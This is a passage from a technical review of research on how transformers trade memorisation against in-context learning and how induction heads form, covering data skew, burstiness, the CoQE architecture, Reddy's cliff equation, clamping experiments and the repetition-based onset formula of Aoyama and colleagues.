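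They also tried a real language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on eight questions about where people live. Four paired ordinary names with real cities, such as Kaitlyn with Kingston, and four used invented strings. The model learned all the ordinary pairs and two of the invented ones. Then they put a conflicting fact in the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lives in "Kjheergg", and asked where she lives. The model had followed the prompt in all eight cases before the extra training, but did so in only four afterwards.

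Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that memorised facts can override the context in real language models. But only two of the four failures were memorised answers. The other two, "Kxxh" and "Kjee", were garbled versions of the city in the prompt, which suggests the extra training also damaged the model's ability to copy strange strings. When the prompt named a well-known city such as Toronto, the model almost always followed it. The experiment shows that a little memorisation can interfere with use of the context, but it didn't vary how common the facts were, so it doesn't test the theory's main claim.

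### Changing the network or its training

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) changed the training procedure to try to make a network keep both abilities whatever the data look like. Their small transformer had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective, either from its position in a simple sentence or from memory. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, a tenth of which could be either. With ordinary training, the network tended to use memory for the most common words and context for the rarest under several degrees of skew in word frequency, but a high skew exponent of 1.5 removed most of its use of context.

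The network also lost its early ability to handle words it had never met. Anand and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly resetting the word vectors during the first part of training, then letting them settle. While the resets continue, memorised facts about a word don't last, so the network has to learn from the sentence. The networks trained this way handled unseen words almost perfectly and still used memory for common ones. However, the researchers searched for the best reset schedule for each distribution, and when Chen and colleagues tried a version of the method on Omniglot images at exponent 1, in-context learning was at chance.

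Chen and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They first looked at the vector that a standard transformer's last layer produces for the query. In a network trained at exponent 2, the vectors for different characters formed separate groups, but changing the labels in the context barely moved them. At exponent 0, the vectors shifted with the context's labels but did not separate by character. At exponent 1, they partly separated by character and shifted somewhat with the labels. Chen and colleagues concluded that information about the character and information about the context's labels compete for room in the same vectors.

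Their alternative, called CoQE (for "context-query encoding"), keeps the two apart until the last step:

1. A sample encoder turns each image into a vector without access to the other images.
2. The network stores one vector for every label, as a form of memory.
3. A transformer reads the context and produces a new vector for each label that appears there. These replace the stored vectors for that sequence.
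4. The score for each label is the inner product of its vector with the query's vector (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results).

The table compares a standard 12-layer transformer with a CoQE network after 100,000 steps. Each has about a million weights. Scores are percentages, and random guessing would score 50 on in-context learning.

| Training data | Transformer: ICL | Transformer: IWL | CoQE: ICL | CoQE: IWL |
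|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0, 90% bursty | 73 | 4 | 89 | 81 |
| Exponent 1, 90% bursty | 84 | 65 | 90 | 82 |
| Exponent 2, 90% bursty | 50 | 98 | 86 | 63 |
| Exponent 0, 10% bursty | 51 | 52 | 90 | 88 |

CoQE was good at both memorising common items and learning rare ones from context in most conditions, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But at exponent 2 it memorised much less well than the standard transformer, which scored 98 per cent.

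It is less clear that separating the vectors solved the problem. CoQE needed random noise on its scores during training. Without it, in-context learning fell to 55 per cent while in-weights learning rose to almost 100. Noise alone is not enough either, since it slightly hurt the standard transformer. The design also builds in much of the desired behaviour, because any label in the context gets a new vector. The patterns in the standard transformer's vectors could just as easily result from its strategy as cause it, since a network that hasn't memorised the characters would gain little from separating them.

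In a test closer to language, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on short arithmetic problems and then replaced some of the numbers with letters. The version that processed the question separately from the given facts was much better at using the new facts. But the method needs a single-value answer and a clear boundary between context and query, and most text has neither.

### Is language's exponent a coincidence?

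Word frequencies in natural languages follow an exponent of about 1, the same value at which Stephanie Chan's networks kept both abilities. Her group described the match as a coincidence, though an intriguing one, and Chen and colleagues call it a "fortunate coincidence", so it may not explain why language models can do both.

They are probably right about the number itself. Changing only the size of the network destroyed the balance at exponent 1, whereas language models of very different sizes have both abilities. Chen and colleagues also repeated the classification experiment using word vectors from three of Meta's Llama models instead of images, with similar words grouped into 1,200 classes. They kept the exponent at 1 and nine in ten sequences bursty. The standard transformer memorised almost everything and stayed at chance on in-context learning.

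The gating theory gives another reason for doubt. In that theory, the exponent matters only because it affects how many times each item appears in training. A word that makes up one in ten million tokens still appears 100,000 times in a trillion tokens. So if there were an ideal exponent, it should change with the amount of training.

The general shape of the distribution is a more plausible explanation. Text has common items that are useful to memorise, and Bryan Chan's group note that memorisation helps at the start of a document anyway, because there is no useful context yet. Text also has a long tail of rare items that, unlike a fixed set of characters, doesn't run out, because new names and combinations of words keep appearing. Bratulić and colleagues suspect that language is hard to memorise, which would favour in-context learning whatever the exponent. All of this extrapolates from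 small classifiers, and the experiments on language-model pretraining described later test the effect of skew more directly.

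## How does such data build an induction head, and why does it appear suddenly?

Stephanie Chan's group tested what their networks could do but didn't look for the circuit responsible, which would have been hard to find in a 12-layer transformer. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) simplified both the data and the network until a single induction head could solve the task. Reddy could then watch the head form and write an equation that explains why it forms so abruptly.

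### A smaller version of the Omniglot experiment

Reddy replaced the drawings with points in a 63-dimensional space. Each class has a random centre, and each item is its class's centre plus some noise:

item = (centre + ε × noise) / √(1 + ε²)

The division keeps all items about the same length, however large the noise. A training sequence has eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item whose label the network must predict. As in Chan's experiment, a class keeps the same label throughout training.

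| Setting | Meaning | Value unless varied |
|---|---|---|
| K | number of classes | 1,024 |
| L | number of labels, which the classes share | 32 |
| B | burstiness: how often each class in the context appears there | 1 |
| ε | variation within a class | 0.1 |
| α | Zipf exponent | 0 |

With B = 1, the context contains eight classes once each, including the target's. With B = 2, it contains four classes twice each. Reddy could also replace some of these sequences with random draws, in which the target's class is almost always missing.

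The network has two attention layers with one head each, the minimum for an induction circuit. Their output goes to a three-layer MLP classifier, which is deep enough to memorise every class. Sequences start at random positions, which encourages the first layer to learn a rule like "attend to the previous token" instead of "attend to position 5".

This small network reproduced Chan's findings on the number of classes, burstiness, variation within classes and the Zipf exponent.

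The one difference was that Reddy's network always ended up memorising if any of the training sequences were random draws, whereas Chan's learned from context when one sequence in ten was random. Reddy points out that a network can't bring the loss to zero by using the context if some contexts lack the answer. But that was also true of Chan's data, so it doesn't explain the difference.

### What changes first inside the network

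To make the induction head form quickly, Reddy added training sequences with new classes and random labels, which the network can solve only from the context. Accuracy on new classes then rose slowly for a long time before it jumped to almost 100 per cent. Reddy tracked four quantities, known as progress measures, to see what was changing:

| Progress measure | Definition | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
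| Context-label accuracy | probability that the network's answer is one of the labels in the context | slow phase |
| Target-labels association | total attention from the target to those labels, in layer 2 | slow phase |
| Item-label association | attention from a token to the one just before it, in layer 1 | at the jump |
| Target-item-label association | attention from the target to the correct label, in layer 2 | at the jump |

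In the slow phase, the network learns that the answer is one of the labels in the context. Guessing among those labels raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The two halves of the induction circuit then appear together at the jump. All six training runs followed this order closely.

That doesn't show that the slow phase is needed for the jump. To test this, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a hand-built induction head with only three adjustable numbers. The first set how strongly each token attends to the one before it, the second set how strongly the target attends to a label whose item matches, and the third gave the target a general preference for labels over items. This reduced network made the same jump even with the third number fixed at zero, so the jump doesn't require a general preference for labels. The other two numbers and the classifier were also enough to reproduce all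 the effects of the data.

Next, Reddy cut the number of labels to eight and put all eight in every context, so guessing among the context's labels no longer helped. Only two of six runs of the reduced network then learned to use the context. The other four slowly settled on a poor solution, and the full network became unreliable too. Learning to guess among the context's labels first therefore seems to help the induction head form.

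### An equation with a cliff

Reddy explained the connection with a model that has three parameters, all zero at the start of training. Here p is the strength of attention to the previous token, m is the strength of matching, and r (for "readout") is how strongly the classifier turns a retrieved label into a prediction. For N pairs in the context and L labels in total, the model works as follows:

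1. In the first layer, the correct label attends to the item just before it. About N other tokens compete for this attention, so the item gets a share of e^p / (e^p + N).
2. In the second layer, the target compares itself with what the first layer wrote at each position. The correct label's score is y = m × e^p / (e^p + N). It gets a share e^y / (e^y + 2N) of the target's attention, and each of the 2N other tokens gets 1 / (e^y + 2N).
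3. The classifier multiplies these shares by r. The correct label's score is then higher than that of any other label in the context by z = r(e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N), and higher than that of a label outside the context by z′ = r × e^y / (e^y + 2N).

The loss is

ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

With 32 labels, the loss starts at ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Changing m or p has no effect at first, because what attention retrieves doesn't affect the classifier while r is zero. The loss initially has a slope only with respect to r. Evenly spread attention still retrieves a little of each label in the context, so raising r makes those eight labels more likely than the other 24. The slope is (L − N) / (L(2N + 1)), which is only 0.044 here because each token gets 1/17 of the attention. This produces the slow phase, which can't take the loss below ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

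As r grows, better attention lowers the loss more. The table shows the loss calculated from the equation as y rises from 0 to 1, which raises the correct label's share of attention from 6 to 15 per cent.

| r | Loss at y = 0 | Loss at y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 3.06 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 2.23 | 0.08 |

The same small improvement in attention reduces the loss about 25 times as much at r = 50 as at r = 1. Training therefore begins to raise m quickly, and once m is large, p matters as well. Raising p can make m up to nine times as effective, because the item's share in the first step starts at only 1/9. Each improvement increases the effect of the others, so the loss drops suddenly, in what Reddy calls a cliff, even though the data and training procedure don't change at that moment.

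The equation also explains the failed runs. When L = N, the last term disappears and r also has no slope at the start. The starting point is then a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. One way down leads to the induction head and another to the poor solution, so small random differences can determine which one a run reaches.

The equation leaves out the randomness of training and the limited size of the vectors. Reddy also notes that language models often use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. This would make r positive from the start and might remove the slow phase.

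### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Progress measures show when each part of the circuit appears, but not which part is delaying the others. To find that out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened throughout training. They made one part of the circuit work perfectly from the first step and let the network learn the rest. They call this clamping, and took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control the activity of brain cells with light.

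Their task was simpler than Chan's. Each sequence showed two Omniglot characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters as the query. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. A two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer first plateaued at a loss of ln 2, where it guessed between the two labels in the context. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent, and it worked on new characters too.

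Clamping can show whether the parts still to be learned depend on each other. Suppose training must find numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this value is about 0.01, so the loss starts on a plateau. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is 0.9, and a approaches 1 along a smooth curve with no plateau. So if the loss still shows a plateau and a sudden drop after clamping, at least two of the remaining parts probably depend on each other. If the loss falls smoothly, the remaining part can be learned by itself.

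Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with one active head in its second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | all the rest | much the same |
| The whole first layer | matching, copying the label | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
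| Copying the label | first layer, matching | a short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying the label | matching | a nearly smooth fall |
| Correct attention in the second layer | copying the label | a smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts interact to produce the phase change. The first layer has to attend to the previous token and pass its content along, the second layer has to match the query with that content, and the network has to copy the retrieved label to its output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

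The exact durations are less certain than the pattern, because the clamp on the first layer also kept its output separate from the rest of each token's vector, which made the remaining task a little easier. Ordinary progress measures would not have shown part of the pattern. When Singh and colleagues took snapshots of normal training and perfected the second layer's attention in each one, the loss still dropped suddenly, even though the network learns copying smoothly when that is all it has to learn. This suggests that a part can appear suddenly just because learning it depends on the other parts.

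With all eight heads active, several induction heads formed. The strongest one reached 98 per cent accuracy alone, but the others did about as well without it. A network with any one of these heads could also learn the task, but more slowly. The extra heads seem to speed up training, and they make it risky to judge a head's importance by deleting it. Such backups might partly explain why deleting the top-scoring head had little effect in some of the language models described earlier.

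Singh and colleagues also found a reverse version of the circuit in some networks trained with only two labels in total. These networks attended to the wrong label and subtracted it from the prediction. Every context in this case contains both labels, the condition that creates a second path to lower loss in Reddy's equation.

### Why more classes can delay the induction head

Singh and colleagues then varied the data and found that adding either classes or labels delayed the phase change. Adding classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. This makes sense, because the network must tell more items apart in the first case and more labels apart in the second. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they didn't test this.

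The result for classes seems to contradict Reddy and Chan, who both found that more classes help in-context learning. However, their networks could also memorise the labels, which Singh and colleagues' networks could not do. More classes probably slow both in-context learning and memorisation, but slow memorisation more.

Reddy explains the other effects of the data as a race of this kind. The network learns the two strategies at different speeds until the loss is close to zero, and whichever has reduced the loss more by then handles more of the task. More classes and more variation within them slow memorisation, while burstiness speeds up the induction head by putting more useful examples in the context. Memorisation stops once the induction head works, because almost no loss is left.

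At a Zipf exponent of 1, the rare classes keep the loss high enough for the induction head to form. Bryan Chan's group used a gating theory to explain the balance between the two strategies at this exponent by which one predicts better. The race between them depends on which one the network learns sooner, so one can win early even if the other would be just as good after more training.

The effect of the number of labels is harder to explain with Reddy's equation. In the equation, adding labels makes the initial slope for r slightly steeper, which would help the network start sooner. But the equation uses a single r for all labels, so it leaves out learning to copy each label, the step that took longer in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

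### How long the wait lasts

Reddy chose the three parameters because they seemed to capture what the network was doing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derived similar parameters from the training of a simplified two-layer transformer. Each sequence had new random items, labels and position vectors, so the transformer had nothing to memorise.

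The transformer has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors, or about 115,000 if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, each update uses the average over all possible data, and rotating the random vectors doesn't change how likely they are. Under these assumptions, the symmetry of the data cancels every other change.

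In experiments, only three of the 19 directions grew large, and they correspond to Reddy's p, m and r. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner, so changes elsewhere in the network weren't helping it form.

They then calculated how long each of the three takes to reach half strength. For large N, the time for r grows in proportion to the number of pairs in the context, while the times for m and p grow with its square. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait for an induction head about four times as long. The parameters always emerge in the order r, m, p:

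1. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up a share of this average proportional to 1/N, which gives r a weak signal to grow.
2. Once r is in place, matching becomes useful. It needs some trace of each item at the position of its label, and even untrained attention leaves one, because each position averages over the tokens up to that point. The first item makes up 1/2 of the average at its own label, 1/4 at the second label and 1/6 at the third. This trace is also weak in a long context, and combining the two weak signals gives a slope proportional to 1/N².
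3. Once matching works, a stronger trace is immediately valuable, so p grows quickly.

The previous-token head therefore forms last, even though it does the first step of the computation. The heads can form even though each is useless without the other, because the untrained first layer already does this first step very weakly, which is enough for matching to begin.

The timing result also assumes that only the three parameters can change, that all the vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the answer is always in the last pair. The network can't exploit the answer's fixed position, because the random position vectors don't indicate which pair is last. Experiments with this simplified model matched the predicted growth with N.

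### When some of the answers are worth memorising

Most of the same researchers added memorisation to the theory the following year. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) divided tokens into common and rare. Each common token is usually followed by the same token, as "New" is by "York", but sometimes by a different one. Rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence, so the network can predict what follows them only from the context.

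In a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, the theory allows 28 directions of change in the matrices that it covers. In experiments, four of them accounted for nearly all of the learning. Three formed the induction head, and the fourth linked each common token directly to its usual partner. Separate tests confirmed that the first three produced in-context learning and the fourth produced in-weights learning. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four directions, both abilities developed much as they had before.

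The direct link formed first, since it doesn't depend on several parts working together. Once it had formed, the induction head received less training signal, because the network could already predict many of the answers. If f is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner, then the signal is about

f + (1 − f)v

times what it would be without memorisation. For example, if 20 per cent of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 10 per cent of the time, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. The induction head would still form, but later. If there were no rare tokens and no unusual partners, the signal would almost vanish. The formula is accurate when the vocabulary is large and the network has memorised the common pairs thoroughly.

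The reverse happened in Reddy's work, where the induction head formed first and stopped memorisation. Both outcomes occur because the strategy that develops first removes the errors that would have trained the other.

Burstiness strengthens the training signal for an induction head. Musat and colleagues proved that if the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong, provided that irrelevant pairs far outnumber relevant ones. In Chan's bursty sequences, three of the eight images belonged to the query's class, so the formula may not be accurate there.

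The theory also assumes that all common tokens are equally common and that rare ones never recur, so it leaves out the middle of a Zipf distribution, where the choice between memory and context is least clear. Musat and colleagues proved that weights that start within the allowed directions stay there. They did not prove that ordinary random weights move towards those directions, though the weights did so in their experiments.

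### How far the accounts agree

All these accounts trace the plateau to parts of the circuit that are of little use until the others work, but they divide the circuit slightly differently. Reddy's p covers only attention to the previous token, while Singh and colleagues also include passing on that token's content. The difference matters because supplying the attention pattern alone hardly affected the phase change.

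The data don't fully determine which heads make up the circuit. Musat and colleagues found that three different pairs of heads could form an induction circuit in a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. The initial weights determined which pair did. A large starting weight in one circuit sometimes helped a second circuit form, apparently by holding back the third.

Other experiments have found a similar sudden onset. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), which studies a task that includes Reddy's as a special case, the induction head emerged in a single learning phase. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), a network that had to follow a chain of associations learned slowly for 450 passes through the data, then suddenly formed an induction head, and further heads soon built on it. This fits Reddy's suggestion that simple uses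 of the context prepare a network for more complex ones.

The effect of varied data is less consistent. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained networks on Markov chains (random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before) and found that more diverse data had almost no effect on whether the circuit formed. It varied the rules that generate the sequences, whereas Singh and colleagues varied the number of items the network had to tell apart.

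These theories are also difficult to turn into predictions for language models. Induction heads appear early in the Pythia models, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). But Pythia learns from its prediction of every token, while the small networks learned only from their prediction of the last token in each sequence. The small networks' contexts also consist of neat pairs, so N is easy to count. In ordinary text, repeats can be a few words or several pages apart, and the theories don't define N for such text.

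## How much repetition does a language model need to form induction heads?

Aoyama and colleagues measured when induction heads form in language models trained on ordinary text, and how much repetition this requires. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch for a single pass over a billion tokens of English web text. Most models had two layers, eight heads per layer and about 50 million weights.

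### Later onset and slower growth

A model reads a batch of sequences for each weight update. The batch size is the number of sequences, and the context size is the length of each one in tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with a context size of 1,024, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 with a batch size of 16.

In each run they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. This score usually stays near zero for a while, climbs abruptly and then levels off, so they fitted three connected straight lines to it. The point where the first line meets the second is the onset, and the slope of the second line shows how fast the heads grow after that. The distinction matters because the training settings affected the two differently:

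| Change | Onset, counted in updates | Growth after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | earlier | no clear change |
| Larger context | earlier | faster |
| More sequences with a repeated pair | no clear change | faster |

With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed at all.

A larger context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs of adjacent tokens per sequence. To separate these effects, the researchers cut the web text into stretches of 64 tokens and chose them so that between 30 and 100 per cent contained a repeated pair. They selected stretches instead of editing them because adding or removing words would have broken the syntax. At 30 per cent, induction heads did not form. More repetition made the heads grow faster but didn't clearly change when they began to form.

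Aoyama and colleagues concluded that the onset of induction heads depends on the number of tokens per update, and that their growth depends on how often repeated pairs appear in training. The evidence that repetition doesn't affect the onset is fairly weak. Only seven runs had an onset to compare, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. In those runs, the onset tended to come earlier with more repetition (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

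### A formula for the onset

The researchers then fitted a formula to 35 models. These included larger models of their own, with 125 and 350 million weights, and six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. If B is the batch size and C the context size, the number of updates before the onset is

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where T is about 575,000. (The February 2026 preprint by Aoyama and colleagues gave T as 750,000, but this didn't match its own regression, in which the logarithm of T is 13.26. The final version leaves the figure out.)

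For example, with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should start to form after 575,000 / (16^0.37 × 1,024^0.62) ≈ 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so that is about 46 million tokens. In three runs with different random seeds, they started to form after about 3,200 updates on average.

The table makes the same comparison for all six settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds:

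| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula is roughly right, though in one case the heads took over 50 per cent longer to form than predicted. A token count alone can mislead because the number of tokens needed depends on batch size. According to the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23 per cent but doubles the tokens in each update, so total tokens rise by 55 per cent. This may be why earlier estimates of the onset ranged from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

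Across the 35 models, the correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the tokens per update as a factor, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a stricter test, the formula was fitted to four-fifths of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

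Model size had no detectable effect on the onset, but the estimate is imprecise. A model 100 times larger could start forming induction heads after about half as many updates, 1.8 times as many, or any number in between. All six Pythia models used the same batch and context sizes, so the effects of these settings are untested above 350 million weights. The formula predicts an onset at about 390 updates for the Pythia settings. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Pythia's induction heads appear at around step 1,000, because the onset is only the start of the rise.

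An earlier onset does not necessarily make a better model. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size kept making the onset earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. This is probably because larger batches mean fewer updates on a fixed amount of text.

### Frequency and reliability

Counting the sequences that contain a repeated pair is a crude measure of repetition, because a sequence with one repeat counts as much as a sequence with ten. Aoyama and colleagues therefore defined two finer measures. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, each of which gives an induction head something to match. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as in an earlier occurrence, so that copying would give the right answer.

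Take this ten-word sequence, with each word as one token:

*the cat sat and the cat ran and the dog*

Four of the ten words have occurred before: the second "the", the second "cat", the second "and" and the third "the". The frequency is therefore 4/10, or 0.4. "Cat" follows the second "the", as it did the first, and "the" follows the second "and", as it did the first. But "ran" follows the second "cat" and "dog" follows the third "the", and neither pair has appeared before. Copying works in two of the four cases, so the reliability is 0.5.

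To control both quantities, the researchers generated artificial text. They counted how often each token in a 10,000-token vocabulary followed each other token in web text, then sampled 64-token sequences from these counts. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, they forced tokens and pairs to recur at the chosen rates. They trained one model for each of 60 combinations of frequency (1 to 90 per cent) and reliability (10 to 90 per cent).

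The combinations that produced induction heads were separated from the rest by a fairly clear boundary, and lowering either quantity far enough prevented the heads from forming. At a frequency of 10 per cent, they formed when the reliability was 30 per cent or more, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. At a reliability of 10 per cent, they didn't form at any frequency. The researchers summarised the boundary with a fitted curve:

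reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378

This is where the fitted model predicts a best prefix-matching score of 0.5:

| Frequency | Reliability needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

Rare repetition can therefore be enough if it is highly reliable. The curve is approximate, and Aoyama and colleagues count heads as formed at a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 30 per cent, which is slightly below it.

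The score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. For example, text with a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 90 per cent produced induction heads, but text with a frequency of 90 per cent and a reliability of 10 per cent did not, even though 9 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair in both.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that, without using the context, a model gives the token to be copied a probability of 2 per cent. If copying is right 90 per cent of the time, raising this probability to 90 per cent lowers the loss by about 3.2 nats on average each time. If copying is right only 10 per cent of the time, the best probability is 10 per cent, which lowers the loss by only 0.08 nats. A text where the reliable case occurs at 10 per cent of tokens contains as many repeated pairs as one where the unreliable case occurs at 90 per cent. But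 an induction head would lower the average loss per token by 0.32 nats in the first text and only 0.08 in the second.

### Does the boundary hold for real text?

In the web text used for training, the researchers measured a frequency of 46 per cent and a reliability of 14 per cent with a context of 1,024 tokens. According to the fitted curve, induction heads need a reliability of 21 per cent at that frequency, but the models trained on this text still formed them. With a context of 64 tokens, the reliability was only 7 per cent, and heads still began to form.

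One likely reason is that every token in the artificial text had the same repetition rates, while the rates in real text vary from token to token. A common word such as "the" recurs constantly but has many possible followers, whereas the first part of an unusual surname is nearly always followed by the rest of it. A model could learn to copy from the names even though the common words lower the average reliability. Aoyama and colleagues note that they didn't vary repetition rates across tokens and leave open how much this matters. So the boundary shows how frequency and reliability trade off, but its numbers aren't minimum requirements for a real corpus.

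Reliability also differs greatly between corpora. At 1,024 tokens, it was 54 per cent in The Pile, a mixed collection of texts, nearly four times as high as in the web text. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also matters, because one with a smaller vocabulary cuts words into more pieces and so creates more repeats. The researchers measured these differences but did not train models to test how they affect induction heads.

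### Nine artificial languages

The 60 models all learned from text based on the same statistics of English. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues designed the statistics themselves and varied three properties:

- **Local dependency.** The current token affects which token comes next. Without this, the language draws every token independently.
- **Categories.** Tokens belong to groups, and tokens in the same group tend to have similar followers, as nouns do in English.
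- **The distribution of token frequencies.** It was uniform, bell-shaped (Gaussian) or Zipfian.

A language without local dependency can't have categories in this sense, which leaves three kinds of language for each distribution, or nine in all. The researchers generated text from each language at three levels of repetition.

| Frequency and reliability | Languages that produced induction heads |
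|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | none |
| 10% and 30% | only the Zipfian language with local dependency and categories |
| 90% and 90% | all six languages with local dependency |

Skewed frequencies and categories therefore mattered only near the boundary. With frequent and reliable repetition, heads formed even when all tokens were equally common. Skew mattered less here than in the Omniglot experiments, where it determined whether one network could both memorise and learn from context. The two results are compatible because the question here was only whether a copying circuit would form.

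The evidence that skew and categories help at all comes from a single language. That language stood out on every measure, but all the measures came from the same training run, and a result this close to the boundary could depend on chance.

Local dependency was necessary for induction heads as measured by the prefix-matching score, since no language without it produced them even at the highest level of repetition. But in some of these languages, the models still completed repeated pairs well, and some heads strongly promoted the correct token. These models apparently learned to copy without a head that attends in the standard way, but the researchers don't know how. The training text also wasn't truly independent, because forcing pairs to repeat made later tokens depend on earlier ones. Next tokens were also much harder to predict in these languages (an entropy of 9.5 to 13.3 bits, compared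 with 6.2 to 6.5), which could itself have affected what the models learned. It is safer to conclude that local dependency affects how a model copies than that copying requires it.

### Why repetition shortens the wait

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) offers a theory of why repetition helps. Sparse attention is attention concentrated on a few tokens, as in both halves of an induction circuit. The paper starts with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A model reads T random vectors of d numbers each and must output a fixed linear transformation of the last one. It has to learn both which position to attend to and which transformation to apply. At first it attends equally to every position, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of the attention.

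Let w be the strength of the correct transformation in the model's weights, and let a be how much higher the relevant position's attention score is than the others. If the relevant vector appears B times in the context (B no longer stands for batch size here), then early in training

rate of change of w = λ(1 + a)

rate of change of a = λw

λ = B / (T√d)

Both w and a start at zero, and a can't grow at first because its rate of change depends on w. The transformation slowly starts to form, which makes better attention useful, and better attention then speeds up the learning of the transformation. In Reddy's equation, too, the readout has to grow before attention can improve.

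The plateau's length is proportional to T√d / B, multiplied by a slowly changing logarithm. With 512 vectors (T) of 64 numbers each (d), T√d is 4,096. If the relevant vector appears four times (B = 4), dividing by B gives 1,024. Simulations matched the theory almost exactly. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, repetition within the context shortened the plateau slightly less, in proportion to B^0.8.

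Repetition across training examples works in another way. Instead of repeating a vector within one sequence, Zucchet and colleagues used the same special vector as the relevant one in a share p of all sequences. The length of the plateau was then proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the denominator is about 4, so the plateau is about a quarter as long as without repetition. The model quickly learns to transform the special vector. This is enough to draw its attention to the right position, which helps it learn about all the other vectors. But with enough training, a model that has seen more varied data does better.

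The researchers then tested these ideas on a task that requires an induction head. A small transformer reads a list of pairs followed by the first member of one pair, and must give the second. Learning time grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long. This exponent is close to the value of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived for their simplified transformer. Learning time also grew as the vocabulary size to the power of 0.79.

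Repeating the relevant pair within the context made the transformer learn up to four times faster. Choosing the queries more often from two favoured tokens made it learn up to twice as fast. The tests contained no repetition, so the transformer had learned to handle more than the repeated cases.

But too much repetition did harm. If the relevant pair appears several times, a model can often succeed by giving the most common partner in the context, without matching anything. Networks that did this kept improving on the training data but did badly on the tests. Some recovered late in training, apparently because sequences without repetition still appeared occasionally. Stephanie Chan's group had designed their bursty sequences to block the same shortcut.

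### Why longer contexts can help or hurt

Longer contexts delayed the induction head in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments but made it form earlier in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments. The disagreement is partly about whether training is measured in updates or tokens. In the table of six settings, with a batch size of 16, extending the context from 64 to 2,048 tokens cut the number of updates needed from about 20,300 to 2,900 but raised the number of tokens from 21 million to 94 million.

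Longer sequences saved updates because a language model predicts every token, so a sequence that is twice as long gives twice as many predictions per update. Longer sequences also contain more repeated pairs, and those pairs are more reliable. In the task with pairs and a query, each sequence has only one answer to predict, however long it is, so adding pairs only adds more wrong places to attend to.

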